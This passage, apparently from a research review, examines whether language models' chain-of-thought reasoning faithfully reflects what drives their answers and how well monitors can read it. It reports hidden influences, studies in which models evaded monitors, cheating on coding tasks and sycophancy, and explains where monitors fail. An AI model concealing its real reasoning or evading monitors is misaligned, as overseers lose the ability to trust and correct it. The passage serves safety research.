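The prompt is the same in both terms, so any difference must come from the reasoning text. When the hint was about a professor's opinion, the difference was statistically distinguishable from zero for all three small models (two Llama models and Gemma-3-4B) on all three question sets. Some of the hint's influence therefore passed through reasoning that never mentioned the hint.

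Sampling more traces also helped in some cases. For Gemma-3-4B, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the professor was close to 90%. For the other two small models it stayed below 50%, and for hints in data tags more samples made little difference. These results show that the traces carry some information about how the model chose its answer. But a reader normally sees only one trace, and if it doesn't mention the professor, the reader doesn't know why the model chose that answer.

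### Reasoning as computation and as justification

A model given the hint "a professor believes the answer is A" can settle on A without working through the problem, then write an argument for it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) calls this post-hoc reasoning. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues distinguish such justification from reasoning that the model needs to reach its answer. They argue that tests with such hints had mostly sampled justification, and that reasoning is much easier to monitor when it is part of the computation.

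Their own experiments on Google's Gemini models support this. When a model could use a hint only after several steps of arithmetic, it no longer followed the hint without mentioning it, as Duzan and Cooper Stickland report. Emmons and colleagues also told models to evade a monitor, and the models succeeded only with detailed strategies or repeated attempts.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, gives two reasons why written reasoning might reveal what a model is doing. Some tasks are too hard for the model to complete without writing out its steps, and on others it tends to write them out even though it doesn't have to. Testing whether a model mentions a simple hint measures only this tendency. A dangerous plan with many stages may require written steps, so a poor score on simple hints is weak evidence that a monitor would miss such a plan. But a biased hiring decision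 needs no plan, so simple hints are a good model for it.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland checked the argument by making their irrelevant details harder to use. They replaced the remark about the airline with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt. In a shortened example, one company operates the airline, another handles its baggage, and a third link leads to a fine for withholding overtime pay. The chains in the tests had six links for most models and 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which could follow shorter chains without written reasoning.

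On the everyday choices that could be rewritten this way, needing to reason raised detection from 12% to 51%, so the monitor still missed about half the cases. Detection rose from 6% to 76% for Opus 4.5, but only from 31% to 33% for Grok 3 Mini. The longer chains for Sonnet and Opus also suggest that this benefit may shrink, because as models do more without writing, fewer tasks will require them to write out their reasoning.

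### What a monitor can still detect

The evaluation organisation METR argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that complete faithfulness is the wrong standard for safety work. METR asks instead whether a model's written reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor the model in practice. It compares this reasoning to a scratchpad that the model uses for memory and planning, which can be very informative even if it is not a full account of how the model thinks.

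*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, December 2025) measures monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict a property of a model's behaviour. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses long multiplication to illustrate how this differs from faithfulness. A model that skips the line "2 × 2 = 4" has left out part of its computation, but an observer who knows this fact can still follow the work.

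OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes three kinds of test. Intervention tests change the prompt, as hint tests do, and ask whether the monitor can detect the effect. Process tests ask which steps the model took, such as which theorem it used. Outcome tests ask about a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The measure, called g-mean², is the same for all of them:

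g-mean² = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

The true-positive rate is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and the true-negative rate is how often it leaves other cases unflagged. The score is the product of the two rates, so a monitor that flags everything scores 0 because its true-negative rate is 0. A monitor that flags 80% of the cases with the property and 10% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

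In a hint test, the true positives are hard to count because the model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Guan and colleagues therefore run each question many times with and without the hint. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 6 of 30 runs without the hint and in 18 of 30 with it. The hint then accounts for at least 12 of the 18, or two thirds:

minimum share due to the hint = (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 2/3

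If the monitor finds the hint's influence in 6 of those 18 traces, or one third, its true-positive rate is (1/3) / (2/3) = 0.5. This standard is lenient because the hint may have influenced more than 12 of the runs. It is still better than a test with one run of each kind, where a chance switch can look like the effect of a hint.

This method can also produce false positives. If a hint has no effect, random variation will still make it look effective on about half the questions. Guan and colleagues later used some of the runs to decide whether a question showed a real effect and the rest to calculate the score. After this correction, an apparent fall in monitorability during one training run turned out to be noise, because the model had almost stopped responding to the hint and there was little effect left to detect.

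The 2025 study ran 13 evaluations on OpenAI's o3-mini, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Thinking, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek-R1 model and Kimi K2 Thinking for comparison. In almost every setting, reading the reasoning worked substantially better than reading only the actions and final answers. This is easy to achieve in hint tests, because the answer "B" doesn't show why the model chose it. The result matters more for outcome tests, where the actions could have revealed the cheating.

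OpenAI also found that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. A smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, also helped, and most of the gain came from the model's reasoning before it answered. One test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, had very low scores. These results describe models from 2025, and OpenAI warned that further training could make later ones harder to monitor.

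An average can hide such weak spots. According to Duzan and Cooper Stickland, the OpenAI study reported overall scores of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. They applied the same measure to their own implicit details and got 0.81 for coding and 0.49 for ratings, but only 0.16 for everyday choices and 0.18 for exam questions. A monitor that flagged cases by coin toss would score 0.25. The low scores came from missed cases rather than false alarms.

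Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, combined the true-positive rate from this measure with the distinction drawn by Emmons and colleagues. They left out the true-negative rate because such experiments usually cannot establish that a detail had no influence. They kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without reasoning, so the text could not be a justification for an answer it already had. In one task, Qwen3-8B used a patient's details to choose among ten thyroid diagnoses. The researchers removed one detail at a time and compared the answers over thousands of runs.

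The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never used either detail explicitly, so a doctor who read it would not learn that the diagnosis had depended on them. The problem is this omission rather than bias, since both details may be legitimate medical evidence.

Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model took the patient's sex into account only at the end, after doing its necessary reasoning about other things, such as laboratory values. They added the detail at the point where the answer had settled and left the earlier reasoning unchanged. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence must have occurred while the model was reasoning.

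Using the arithmetic hints in Emmons and colleagues' study took several written steps, whereas a patient's sex can slightly alter many steps that are about other things. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become monitorable when an influence requires many consecutive steps, but they have not tested this. They found failures in four Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 models, the largest with 31 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger models.

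## A correct step and a step the answer depends on

Testing whether a step in a trace is correct doesn't show whether the answer depends on it. That needs a separate test, because a correct step can have no effect on the answer, and the answer can depend on a step that is wrong.

### Four combinations

In the merged network from the dog example, `find[dogs]` marks the two black dogs and misses the brown one, so its F1 is 0.8. The answer still depends on this output because `count` adds up the numbers it receives. If an experimenter changes one of the 1s from `find` to 0, the answer falls from 2 to 1.

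`filter[black]` has the opposite problem. It outputs exactly the black dogs, so an annotator would give it an F1 of 1, but `find` had already selected those dogs and `filter` passed its output on unchanged. If the experimenter removes `filter` and connects `find` directly to `count`, the answer is still 2. Overwriting the output of `filter` would change the answer, because `count` reads it. The answer therefore depends on the numbers at that point in the program but not on the filtering operation, and the experimenter has to decide which of the two to test.

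Suppose that `count` has access to the image and has learned to count black dogs by itself. `find` may then mark all three dogs correctly without affecting the answer. This case is hypothetical, because Subramanian and colleagues never changed a module's output to see whether the answer changed. The table gives all four combinations for `find[dogs]`.

| | Answer depends on `find` | Answer does not depend on `find` |
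|---|---|---|
| **Output correct** | `find` marks all three dogs, `filter` removes the brown one and `count` adds up the rest | `find` marks all three dogs, but `count` gets its answer from the image |
| **Output wrong** | `find` marks only the black dogs and `count` adds them up | `find` marks a bench and a tree, but `count` gets its answer from the image |

The audit contains a real case of a wrong step that the answer depends on. When the researchers removed the sorting modules from their text network, the program for a question about the longest touchdown was reduced to `find[touchdown]`, so `find` had to select only the longest touchdown instead of all of them. The image network that returned the correct count of three from meaningless `find` probabilities is harder to classify. It looks like the bottom-right case, but its counting module received the boxes' visual features weighted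 by those probabilities, so the probabilities may have carried information that `count` used. Neither accuracy nor F1 can show whether they did.

The 2020 audit measured whether module outputs were correct, not whether the answer depended on them, so "unfaithful" means something different there than in most research on chains of thought. In that research, it means that the answer does not depend on the reasoning, or that it depends on something the reasoning leaves out. A network whose `find[dogs]` marks only black dogs is unfaithful in the audit's sense but would pass a test of dependence. A network with correct modules and a counter that ignores their outputs would be faithful in the audit's sense but fail that test. The audit's low scores therefore do not show that the module outputs had no effect on the answers.

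### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, measures how much of an input's influence passes through an intermediate step. The total effect is how much the answer changes when the input changes and the trace changes with it. The natural indirect effect is how much the answer changes when the input stays as it was and only the trace changes, to what it would have been for the new input. Let A(x, T) be the average answer to input x with trace T, and let T(x) be the trace that the system produces for x:

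total effect = A(new, T(new)) − A(old, T(old))

natural indirect effect = A(old, T(new)) − A(old, T(old))

The dog photograph can serve as the new input, and a copy with the middle dog painted brown as the old one. A network that works properly answers 2 for the photograph and 1 for the copy, so the total effect is 1. To find the indirect effect through `filter`, the experimenter keeps the painted copy as the input but gives `count` the output that `filter` produced for the photograph. If `count` only adds up that output, the answer rises to 2 and the indirect effect is also 1, so the whole effect passes through `filter`. If `count` relies on the image instead, the answer stays at 1 and the indirect effect is 0. Zaman and Srivastava's hint experiment has the same form, with the unhinted prompt as the old input and the reasoning from the hinted prompt as the new trace.

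The size of an indirect effect depends on which input change the experimenter chooses, and a step can transmit the full effect of a change that should not alter its output. Painting the middle dog brown, for example, should have no indirect effect through `find[dogs]`, because there are three dogs in either picture. In the merged network the indirect effect is 1, because `find` marks the middle dog only when it is black.

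*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a mediator to models that drive cars. Such a model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it and then outputs a path. If an experimenter overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", a faithful model must produce a path that turns right, and the camera images must not be able to restore the original path by another route. The paper also argues that any model meeting this standard will write steps that agree with the scene and with each other. The merged `find` is a counterexample, because it transmits the dog's colour completely but its output disagrees with the photograph. The proof assumes that if one step produces the next, the two also agree in meaning.

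### Traces that help without being correct

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving the path, each model wrote a log of A*, a standard search algorithm. The log records each cell that A* adds to its list of candidates or finishes with, the distance travelled to that cell, and an estimate of the distance left. A* has exact rules, so a program can replay the log and find the first illegal step.

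A second model learned from the same 500,000 mazes and correct paths, but with the logs swapped between mazes, so each log described the search of a different maze. A third model learned from the paths alone. All three started from random weights. The table shows how they did on new mazes of the same type.

| Training data | Correct paths | Share of correct paths with a valid log |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | – |
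| Paths and correct logs | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Paths and swapped logs | 83.3% | 0% |

The swapped logs helped as much as the correct ones. On a second, cave-like type of maze, models trained with swapped logs scored 89.1%, against 56.2% for models trained with correct logs. When Valmeekam and colleagues mixed the two kinds of log, a small share of swapped logs lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the share approached 100%. They suggest that consistency in the logs' form matters more than correctness.

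Further training with reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the cave model with correct logs from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that had a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Foutter and colleagues saw a weaker version of this in driving. When they compared 200 responses from a model before and after reinforcement learning, the predicted paths had often improved even when an annotator judged the reasoning to be no better or worse.

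The reverse case also occurred in the mazes. In 8.2% of all outputs from the first model trained on correct logs, the log followed the rules of A*, but the model gave a different path from the one the log led to.

Valmeekam and colleagues compared training sets but never edited the log of a trained model. Their experiments show that a log can help without being correct, but not whether the answer depends on what the log contains. The model might use information in a swapped log that no human reader would recognise, or it might benefit only from the extra computation it does while writing the log.

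Their test of a larger, pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, gives less support to the claim that meaning is irrelevant. When trained on paths alone, it solved 99.7% of the standard mazes, so logs could add almost nothing there. With swapped logs, it solved 98.0%. Correct logs clearly helped on mazes with long corridors, where the model solved 99.3% with them, 76.6% with swapped logs and 78.2% with none. Valmeekam and colleagues regard these results as largely consistent with those of the small models, but swapped logs gave Qwen3-8B no real advantage over having no logs on any of the five maze types.

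*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) shows that text can help a language model even when the text has no content. It tested a very small model on lists of numbers, asking whether any three had digits that summed to a number ending in 0 in every position. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in 0. On lists of 12 three-digit numbers, a model that produced a row of dots before answering was right every time. A model trained to answer immediately was right 66% of the time, which the paper describes as close to random. On an easier task with pairs, models scored 93.6% with dots, 78.7% without them and 95.1% with written steps.

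The dots give the network more places to compute. It can add a different pair of numbers at each dot, and a later layer can check all the sums for a matching third number. To test this explanation, the researchers froze everything except the final attention layer and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. The internal activity at the dots therefore held useful intermediate results that a reader could not see.

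To learn to use dots, the model needed training examples that also included written solutions, and these solutions had to split the problem into independent sums. When later steps in the written solutions depended on earlier ones, what the model learned did not carry over to dots in eight of nine runs. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, large models of the time, gained nothing from filler text on common question sets. Pfau and colleagues concluded that this was not a fundamental limit and that later models might learn to use filler text.

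The dots also complicate tests of whether a step is necessary. Deleting a step removes both its words and the computation the model does while processing them. If the answer changes, the experimenter doesn't know which of the two mattered. Replacing the step with different text of the same length is a better test of whether the words matter.

### Concepts shared by the reasoning and the answer

In September 2026, researchers tried to test dependence inside the model instead of in the text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time. The researchers treat each feature as a concept. The model answers a question twice, once directly and once after writing its reasoning, and they note which features are active both times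 at the point where it gives the answer. They then subtract these shared features from the direct run and measure how far the probability of the answer falls:

Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared features removed)

The table gives the average fall across the layers of each model.

| Model | Easy science questions | Science questions using a given set of facts | Logic questions | Maths word problems |
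|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.17 |

Removing the same number of randomly chosen features had a much smaller effect in most cases, so the shared features matter. But overlap between the two runs barely predicted the size of the fall. Among questions with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median fall, where chance would give 50%. The researchers also found shared features with large effects that corresponded to nothing in the written reasoning, and written content that matched none of the most active features.

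Wang and colleagues read a high Δp as evidence of faithful reasoning, but the evidence is indirect because they removed features from the direct run and left the written text alone. They also kept only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, so the model did not need the text to reach its answer. A high Δp shows that the concepts active after the reasoning also support the direct answer, which could be true of an explanation written afterwards. A low Δp is also ambiguous, because Δp cannot be larger than the original probability of the answer. The low values for maths may therefore partly reflect the model's low confidence in its direct answers.

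### Whether an explanation needs both

To explain why the network answered "two", a trace needs steps that are correct and that the answer depends on. If `find[dogs]` correctly marks the dogs but `count` ignores its output, the trace describes the photograph without explaining the answer, and fixing `find` when it makes a mistake would not fix the answer. If the answer does depend on `find[dogs]` but the module marks only black dogs, a developer reading the trace would look at the right module but misunderstand what it does.

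Other uses of a trace require only one of these two properties. A person who wants to check the answer against the photograph can use correct steps even if the network's answer didn't depend on them. Someone who only wants to change the answer needs a step it depends on, regardless of what that step means.

Good reasoning often supports the same conclusion in more than one way, which is a serious objection to requiring that each step be necessary. Suppose a model writes, "The left and middle dogs are black, so there are two. One of the three dogs is brown, which also leaves two." Both sentences are true, and the model may have used both. But either one supports the answer without the other, so a test that deletes one sentence at a time would make both look unnecessary.

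Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, ran such a test on 16 models. On grade-school maths problems, Kimi-K2.5 scored 96% with written reasoning and 2% without it, yet removing a single sentence of the reasoning changed its answer only about 1% of the time. They conclude that the reasoning helps but that individual steps are interchangeable, so users should not trust them as explanations. However, the results would be the same if the model did rely on particular steps but the reasoning contained others that could replace any one that was removed.

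The 2% is also doubtful. Without reasoning, Kimi-K2.5 scored 3% on deciding whether a review was positive or negative, where guessing would get about half right. Basu and Chakraborty tried stricter instructions about the output format, got 0%, and took this as proof that the model could not answer without reasoning. A score so far below chance suggests that the model gave no usable answer or that the scoring missed it. On the maths problems, a single sentence of the reasoning was enough to recover the answer 91% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with 2% for no sentences unless most sentences nearly stated the answer.

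*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) offers part of a solution by defining sufficiency for the whole chain and necessity for each step. Under these definitions, a chain can be sufficient to produce the answer even if no single step is necessary.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, test individual steps in a way that gives backups some credit. They alter a step by slightly changing its numbers, ask for the answer at that point and measure how the model's confidence in its original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too:

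necessity = P(answer | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps intact, step altered)

sufficiency = P(answer | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps altered, step altered)

A step's score is the average of its necessity and sufficiency, ignoring minus signs. The second sentence about the dogs would have a necessity near zero. But if someone changed the first sentence to "so there are three" and the model still answered "two" because of the second, the second sentence's sufficiency would be high.

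Even by this more generous measure, many steps had almost no effect. On competition maths problems, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most were intermediate calculations, but in some the model appeared to check its own work. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier numbers and left a correct check in place, but the model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer.

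Zhao and colleagues also removed many steps at once. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. If the low-scoring steps had mainly backed each other up, removing them together should have lowered accuracy more. They could still have been backups for the steps that remained.

A calculation can score low even if it played a part in the answer, because the question stays intact throughout and the model can redo an easy sum from it without writing it down. A reader cannot tell from the trace whether the model used the written calculation, even if that calculation is correct.

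## How information gets round or through an intended bottleneck

A trace fully explains an answer only if everything the answer depends on passes through the visible steps. In the module networks, information could reach the answer by other routes, and Subramanian and colleagues tested several of them one at a time. Closing a route made the module outputs more accurate, but the network usually answered fewer questions correctly. Language models have similar routes, and developers can close some of them by controlling which text the model receives at each step.

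### Routes round the modules

The table shows the effect of each change. Higher faithfulness scores are better for the image networks, and lower scores are better for the text networks. The last column gives percent accuracy for the image networks and a score out of 100, with partial credit, for the text networks.

| Network | Change | Faithfulness | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Counting module adds up probabilities and no longer sees the image | 0.11 → 0.28 | 71.2 → 68.4 |
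| Image | Counting module allows for overlapping boxes and no longer sees the image | 0.11 → 0.28 | 71.2 → 69.6 |
| Image | Modules no longer see the rest of the sentence | 0.28 → 0.33 | 69.6 → 67.3 |
| Text | Network loses the module that answers directly | 9.5 → 6.9 | 63.5 → 60.8 |
| Text | Network has modules for sorting and comparing | 8.4 → 6.5 | 63.8 → 65.7 |

Without the visual features of the boxes, the counting module can no longer recognise black dogs on its own. The simplest replacement only adds up the probabilities from the step before. It has nothing to learn, so when the count is too high, training has to correct the probabilities. It also makes obvious mistakes, such as counting two boxes around the same dog as two dogs, or twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one dog.

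A small network called graph-count, with fewer than 300 parameters, avoids some of these mistakes. It learns to merge overlapping boxes and discount low probabilities, still without seeing the image. It recovered 1.2 of the 2.8 points of accuracy lost with simple addition, and faithfulness stayed at 0.28.

Both replacements removed the visual features and nearly all of the counting module's learnable parameters, so the results don't show which caused the problem. The size of the improvement also depends on the scoring. When the audit averaged over module uses instead of examples, F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.48 with simple addition but only to 0.43 with graph-count.

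LXMERT's encoding of words was a second source of trouble, because it can mix "black" into "dogs". The researchers therefore blanked out every word that a module was not supposed to use, which left `find[dogs]` with only "dogs". Average recall rose from 0.39 to 0.51, as one would expect if `find` had been marking only the black dogs. But precision fell from 0.37 to 0.29, so the modules also marked more wrong boxes.

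Blanking also removes useful context. The score of `relocate` fell from 0.19 to 0.13, perhaps because a phrase such as "top of" means little without the words around it. In networks with step supervision, where `find` and `filter` were first trained on their own targets, blanking lowered accuracy by 0.9 points instead of 2.3 and raised F1 from 0.36 to 0.47.

The text network included a module, `extract-answer`, for DROP questions that need reasoning the other modules can't express. It picks the answer straight from the encoded passage, and a program could consist of it alone. Such a program visibly explains nothing. Less obviously, using it also weakened the training of the other modules. Whenever the network answered through `extract-answer`, `find` and `filter` learned nothing from the question, and the shared encoder learned to do the reasoning internally. Without `extract-answer`, the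 score of `find` improved from 13.3 to 8.1 (lower is better).

A different problem arises when the network has no module for an operation, because a module named for something else then does the work. For instance, `find` had to pick out the longest touchdown. In one printed example, `find[touchdown run]` missed a two-yard run by Clinton Portis.

The network without sorting and comparison modules scored 8.4, which should be compared with the 6.5 of the full network with step supervision. The text baseline scored 11.2, but it had no targets for its module outputs, so the difference between 11.2 and 8.4 doesn't show that removing modules helps. Subramanian and colleagues describe 8.4 as a deterioration, which makes sense only in comparison with 6.5.

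Including the sorting and comparison modules improved both the answers and the module outputs, so here faithfulness did not reduce accuracy. But the designer has to work out which operations the questions need and build a module for each. For questions that the designer didn't anticipate, the choice is again between allowing a way round the bottleneck and accepting a wrong answer.

### Leakage through soft values

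Information can still leak through the modules when every route round them is closed. Concept bottleneck models predict a label from named concepts alone. These concepts can be hard (yes or no) or soft (a probability between 0 and 1).

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so these concepts should not distinguish them. But if the model gives "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats, and does the reverse for dogs, the second stage can tell them apart by comparing the two probabilities.

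Leakage can occur even when training does nothing to encourage it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", from images of handwritten digits. They had removed every 4 and 5, so the correct answer was always "no". A second network then had to decide from the two predicted probabilities whether each digit was odd or even. Half the digits were odd, so without leakage it should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The probabilities varied with the shape of the digit, and the second network learned to use that variation.

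*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the uncertainty about the label that the soft values remove after the hard values are known:

leakage = H(label | hard concepts) − H(label | hard and soft concepts)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. In the digit example, the hard concepts are always "no", so they leave one full bit of uncertainty about whether a digit is odd. An accuracy of 69% means the soft values supply at least 0.11 of that bit.

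Rounding each probability to yes or no is an obvious but incomplete remedy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) did this on data whose concepts had no connection to the label, and accuracy fell back to about 50%, as it should. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of yes-or-no concepts could together reveal a good deal about an image, although the concepts were random and meaningless.

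Leakage makes the explanation worse and corrections less useful. Havasi and colleagues trained models to identify bird species from 112 concepts such as wing colour. One model used soft concepts, and its training gave them a hundredth of the weight given to the species label. It named the right species for 82.1% of images but got all the concepts right for only 0.1%. When the researchers replaced its concept values with the true ones, it named species less accurately, because the replacement erased the extra information those values had carried.

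A model with hard concepts got every concept right for 68.0% of images and the species right for 79.5%. Havasi and colleagues then let the model use its earlier concept predictions when making later ones, so it could learn, for example, that an animal with scales has no fur. This raised the figures to 81.4% and 81.7%. This bird model took about five times as long to train as the soft ones, but its results show that blocking leakage doesn't have to reduce accuracy much.

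That result depends on the concepts covering everything relevant to the label. Espinosa Zarlenga trained bird models with only 22 concepts. A model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, while one with 500 extra unlabelled values identified 73.3%. The leaky model also responded well to corrections, because its training included cases where the concepts had been replaced with their true values. Espinosa Zarlenga sees little reason to prefer the less accurate model, since 22 concepts would give only a partial explanation in either case.

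This is a good argument if the user wants to correct mistakes. The extra 26 points are a problem for someone who wants to know why the model chose a species, because they come from unnamed values. Havasi and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, sending those values through a separate channel. The developer can then measure how much the label depends on that channel, and switch it off when a full explanation matters more than accuracy.

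In a module network, the choice of counting module affects how useful leakage can be. Suppose again that `find[dogs]` marks the brown dog's colour by giving it 0.60 and the two black dogs 0.95 each. A module that simply adds these scores gets 2.5 instead of 3, so training discourages the code. A more flexible counting module could learn to decode the scores and still return the right number.

### Hiding the question from the answer step

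When a language model writes its answer, it can attend to the question as well as to its reasoning, much as the flexible counting module could use the image as well as the probabilities. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) closed this route in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*. They delete the question after the model has written its reasoning, up to a fixed length, so the same model must predict the answer from the reasoning alone. Training rewards reasoning that makes the correct answer more probable than the original model's reasoning did.

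The table compares this with similar training in which the model could still see the question when it answered.

| Task | Question visible | Question hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of many numbers | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| Science questions | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Short maths word problems | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| Longer maths word problems | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| Exam questions on many subjects | 68.7% | 55.5% |

Hiding the question made almost no difference on three of the five tasks. The 13-point loss on exam questions may reflect how much the reasoning has to reproduce there, including the wording of the answer options. Damaging the reasoning also lowered the probability of the correct answer more than in the comparison models, as one would expect if the model can answer only from its reasoning.

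The sums show how training can make the text a useful part of the calculation. Before training, the model listed all the numbers and gave a wrong total. Afterwards it wrote running totals, such as 6 + 89 = 95 and 95 + 38 = 133, which a reader can check line by line.

But a model could also satisfy the rule by writing the answer in its reasoning and then copying it. Viteri and colleagues argue that a model can't work out a hard answer while processing the question, so it has to use the reasoning. That argument doesn't apply to easy questions or to facts the model has already learned. They also gave the reasoning to other models, including the much weaker GPT-2, and it helped them too. This makes it unlikely that the reasoning contains a private code, but it doesn't rule out copying, because any model can use an answer written outright in the text.

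### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

Another approach lets the model see the question at the start and the end but hides it in between. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, call this factored decomposition:

1. The model reads the question and writes a list of subquestions.
2. The same model answers each subquestion in a new context, without the original question or the other subquestions.
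3. The model receives the answers, inserts them into any subquestions that depend on them, and repeats the process until it has enough information.
4. The model answers the original question with the full list of subquestions and answers in front of it.

One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. The model asked when each band had formed, received 1996 and 2004, and answered yes. In a single context, the model would still have the rest of the question when it answered "When was Paramore formed?", as with `find[dogs]` in a sentence about black dogs. Using a new context has the same purpose as blanking out words in the image network.

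The study tested a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 on 1,200 questions from four sets. For comparison, the model also wrote ordinary chains of thought, and it wrote subquestions and their answers in one continuous context.

| | No reasoning | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
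| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | – | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 16.6 points | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Writing subquestions made the answer depend much more on the steps, even in one context, perhaps because it is clearer how the answer follows from them. But the user's suggestion did even more harm than with ordinary reasoning, and only separate contexts reduced that harm. A reasoning trace, like a neural module network, can therefore pass a test of dependence and still have a bypass.

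Reasoning in separate contexts gave this protection but improved accuracy by only 2.1 points over no reasoning, compared with 6.3 points for ordinary reasoning. Sometimes the model wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, got no answer and repeated it.

The benefit also depended on the kind of bias. In another test, the correct answer to every worked example was option A. This had a similarly small effect on all three kinds of reasoning, changing accuracy by between −2.8 and +2.1 points. The evidence that separate contexts protect against bias therefore comes mainly from tests with suggested answers, on a single model from 2023.

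A suggestion still lowered the score by 9.2 points because the model saw it both when it wrote the subquestions and when it gave the final answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed that the subanswers sometimes supported more than one option. The model then had to choose among those options, and its reasoning did not explain the choice.

### The cost of isolation

Radhakrishnan and colleagues simultaneously changed the number of separate calls to the model and the text available in each. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, changed only the text. Their pipelines split the model's work on a maths problem into several stages, each a separate call. In the strict version, every stage after the first receives only the previous stage's output, while in the full version it also receives the original problem.

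The difference was largest for Gemma-3-12B on competition maths. It solved 15.0% of problems in the strict version, 55.5% in the full version, and 79.5% with a single call and ordinary reasoning. The newer Gemma-4-12B's accuracy fell by 37 points when its later stages could not see the problem. Accuracy did not recover when Bu and colleagues gave the stages a copy of the problem with almost every word blanked out, so the stages needed the problem's content and not just a longer prompt.

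Bu and colleagues treat the difference as the accuracy lost by isolating the stages, but it also measures how much the full version gains from information that bypasses the messages between stages. Someone who read those messages might assume that each stage worked from the previous message. With the messages alone, Gemma-3-12B would have solved 15.0% of the problems, so the other 40.5 points came from reading the problem again.

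How much the strict version loses depends heavily on what the first stage passes on. In a three-stage pipeline, the researchers changed only the instruction for one stage. It asked for either the quantities and the question alone or these plus "every relationship stated between them", and for either a list or prose. The table shows how many points Gemma-3-12B lost in each case.

| | Prose | List |
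|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

A list such as "12 apples, 3 boxes, how many per box?" may leave out that two boxes are already full. The missing relationships are like the missing sorting modules in the text network, because the intended steps have no place for something the answer needs. Here the later stages can't make up for it, and accuracy drops. The effect was smaller on average over nine models, but on all nine, asking for the relationships reduced the accuracy lost by using a list.

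When messages are complete, hiding the problem can reduce accuracy only slightly. But a model told to pass on everything will also pass on things that should not affect the answer. If the original question includes a user's wrong suggestion, a faithful restatement may repeat it. Bu and colleagues measured accuracy but did not test for bias, so it is unclear whether a message can include everything needed for the maths and still leave out the suggestion.

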